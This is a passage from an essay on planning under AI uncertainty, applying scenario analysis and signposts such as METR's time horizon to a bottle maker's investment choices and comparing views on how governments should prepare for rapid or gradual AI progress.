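A singularity spans more than one level, because different decisions depend on different parts of it. Progress in AI over the next two years is at level 3, because it can still be forecast within a range, though a wide one. If METR's trend continues, for example, AI will be able to do month-long programming tasks sometime between April 2027 and early 2029. The world beyond Vinge's horizon is at level 4.

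Many planning mistakes come from treating every question as if it were on the same level. A director who writes "AGI in 2029" into the budget is treating a level 3 question as level 1, and one who refuses to plan at all because nobody can predict what comes after the singularity is treating next year's software contract as level 4.

Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie thought level 4 was rare and usually temporary, since a new market becomes easier to understand as it settles. If Vinge is right, the opposite will happen, and questions now at level 3 will become impossible to analyse. A board that takes this seriously should prefer commitments that end sooner, even if it has no idea when the change will happen.

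### The bottle maker in four futures

Most scenario exercises about AI use the method described in O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*. Planners draw two important uncertainties as crossing axes, which gives four possible futures, and look for actions that make sense in all of them.

Business leaders can choose from several sets of AI scenarios. Snyder (2026) published one, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, through the Wharton business school in November, after six months of AI news that, in his view, often pointed in very different directions. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) details risks and strategies for companies. Its scenarios differ in whether AI improves exponentially or gradually and in whether most workers have the skills to use it.

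In Supercharged Progress, AI improves exponentially and workers adapt. World economic growth approaches 10% a year, though wages fall in most sectors. In the Age of Displacement, AI improves just as fast but workers can't keep up, so unemployment jumps and consumers lose confidence. In the Co-Pilot Economy, an AI bubble has burst, AI improves more slowly, and skilled workers use it as an assistant. In Stalled Progress, AI also improves slowly, but few workers can use it well. Borrowing becomes more expensive and skilled trades become more valuable.

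Here is how some of the bottle maker's options might turn out in each:

| Action | Supercharged Progress | Age of Displacement | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record what furnace operators know | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Keep AI contracts short | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Train all office staff to work with AI | Soon out of date | Mostly wasted | Pays | Pays |
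| Hand purchasing over to AI agents | Pays | Pays, with more risk | Small gain | Loses |
| Build the full plant now, with no guarantees | Pays | Loses | Roughly breaks even | Loses |
| Give electricians long contracts at higher pay | Loses | Loses | Roughly breaks even | Pays |

Recording what the operators know is useful in every scenario because software can use the records if AI improves quickly and new employees can use them if it doesn't. Short AI contracts are also useful in every scenario because they cost little and let the company change its mind. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) considers four futures for the AI market. Short contracts would be worth less in the one where only a few giant suppliers survive. In another, AI models become as interchangeable as generic medicines, and a company that had signed for five years would badly regret it.

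Building the full plant pays off only in Supercharged Progress, where rapid growth would greatly increase drink sales, while the long contracts for electricians pay off only in Stalled Progress. Neither is necessarily a mistake, but the board should recognise that each is a bet on one future and limit how much it stakes.

The World Economic Forum lists "no-regret" moves for any scenario, but some fail in its own scenarios. It recommends investing in collaboration between people and AI, for example, yet in its Age of Displacement scenario the opportunities for such collaboration disappear by 2030. "Start small, build fast, scale what works" is better advice, because a company that starts small can stop without losing much money.

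The four futures also leave out the two events that the bottle maker has most reason to think about. None of them mentions packaging, so the board has to add that uncertainty itself. Even in Supercharged Progress, AGI has not arrived by 2030, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, does include such a case in its "Take-Off" scenario, where AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, growth is substantial and many people lose their jobs. The two cheap actions at the top of the table would do no harm in that future, but they might not help much.

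To tell the futures apart, the board needs at least one signpost for each uncertainty. The World Economic Forum measures AI's ability by the leading models' average score on a test of questions that combine text and images. That score was already 84.2%, so it can't rise enough to show whether progress is exponential. METR's time horizon is a better choice because it has no upper limit. The World Economic Forum admits that no standard measure of workers' AI skills exists, so the board has to watch for the consequences of those skills.

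| Signpost | What it suggests | What the bottle maker does |
|---|---|---|
| METR's doubling time stays below six months through 2027 | AI is improving exponentially | Expands its trial of purchasing agents |
| Global consumer confidence falls from 48.8 to below 44 while productivity growth doubles | Age of Displacement | Postpones new capacity and saves cash |
| Electricians' pay rises much faster than office pay while METR's trend slows | Stalled Progress | Offers electricians longer contracts |
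| A large brewery moves a whole brand out of glass | Cheaper packaging is arriving | Stops spending on capacity |

The signpost about electricians has two parts because data-centre construction could also raise their pay if progress is very fast. The last signpost matters most to this company, and the board can watch for it without following AI.

### Whether AI changes too fast for scenarios

*Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (IMD, 2023), by Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school, argues that scenario planning no longer works. Michel says it suits a single critical uncertainty, as when Shell worried about the price of oil. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and calculates that they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. Nobody can follow that many, so he concludes that companies should give up scenarios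 and concentrate on learning.

Michel used ChatGPT to count the ways to combine two or more of the 24 technologies, and got the wrong number. The correct figure is 16,777,191, but the error makes no difference to his argument. A bigger problem with the argument is that planners don't need a scenario for every combination. The Government Office for Science started in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and asked experts to choose the five most varied and informative. Shell's planners also faced more than one uncertainty, since they had to consider the interests of about a dozen producing countries as well as consumers, governments and rival fuels.

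The claim that AI moves too fast is easier to test, because the Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. It reported that the length of programming tasks leading models could complete had grown from about 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years. Yet the office decided that its five uncertainties still captured the main questions. It made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, renamed a few others, and had to rewrite all the evidence behind them.

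So the questions outlasted the answers. This is fairly good evidence against Michel, although the office was judging its own work, and questions as broad as "how rapidly will AI improve?" are unlikely to become outdated. He is right that detailed scenarios go out of date quickly. If an exercise takes six months, METR's time horizon will more than triple before the managers see the results. A company would do better to spend a few days on rough scenarios every year than half a year on polished ones.

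Like Michel, the World Economic Forum's 2017 *We're moving fast. But nobody knows where we're going* argued that technology was making long-term forecasts obsolete, but it recommended scenario planning as the replacement. Michel's advice to experiment and learn is sound for software, which a company can try cheaply. It doesn't help much with the bottle maker's plant, because nobody can build a fifteen-year plant as an experiment.

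*Strategy in the time of pandemics, climate change and the Kurzweil Singularity* (Camillus, Ramanadhan and Ganapathy, 2021) accepts that some futures are unknowable and suggests that a company base its strategy on what it knows about itself, starting with its purpose and identity. It also suggests using "smart power", which combines hard power, such as payment and pressure, with soft power, such as persuasion.

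A clear purpose can help a company notice more options. If the bottle maker decides that its purpose is to package drinks rather than make glass, it may invest in the new material instead of fighting it. But the board can't work out from its purpose how much to invest or when. The proposal also has the same difficulty as Vinge's advice about starting conditions. If the future were completely unknowable, nobody could say that companies with a strong purpose would do better in it. The idea is most useful at level 3, where a board can use scenarios to check whether its purpose would still make sense in each future.

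### Preparing the public

Governments also have to plan without a date, and their advisers disagree about how much of the planning should concern superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, including how to control new weapons, what rights to give digital minds and who owns resources in space.

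MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't rely on superintelligence to solve all these problems for us, as some people expect, even if it does what we want. They expect some of the problems to arise before such help is available, and some chances to deal with them to close early. For instance, a treaty about resources in space is much easier to agree before anyone can reach them. Preparation can also affect how soon people get help from superintelligent systems and how they use it.

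Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued almost the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however good the technology is. They favour resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over policies designed for superintelligence. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

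The two sides disagree mainly about speed. If change takes decades, governments can wait to settle the rights of digital minds until they exist, and early work on the question is mostly wasted. If it takes a few years, waiting could let whoever acts first decide for everyone.

The two sides agree more on practical advice than on forecasts. Both want governments to make better decisions about AI and strengthen society's defences against dangerous uses of it, by hiring officials who understand the technology and learning quickly about accidents. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, combines the two positions by warning that AI may compress years of progress into months and recommending that policies be tested against several possible futures to find resilient ones.

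A government could use Shell's phantom scenarios to sort the remaining proposals, by asking what it would regret if it prepared for an intelligence explosion that came 15 years late. Officials who understood AI would have been useful throughout those 15 years, and a draft treaty on space would have cost very little. A licensing system that kept most companies out of the market would have done damage every year, so the government would need to be much more confident about the date before introducing it.
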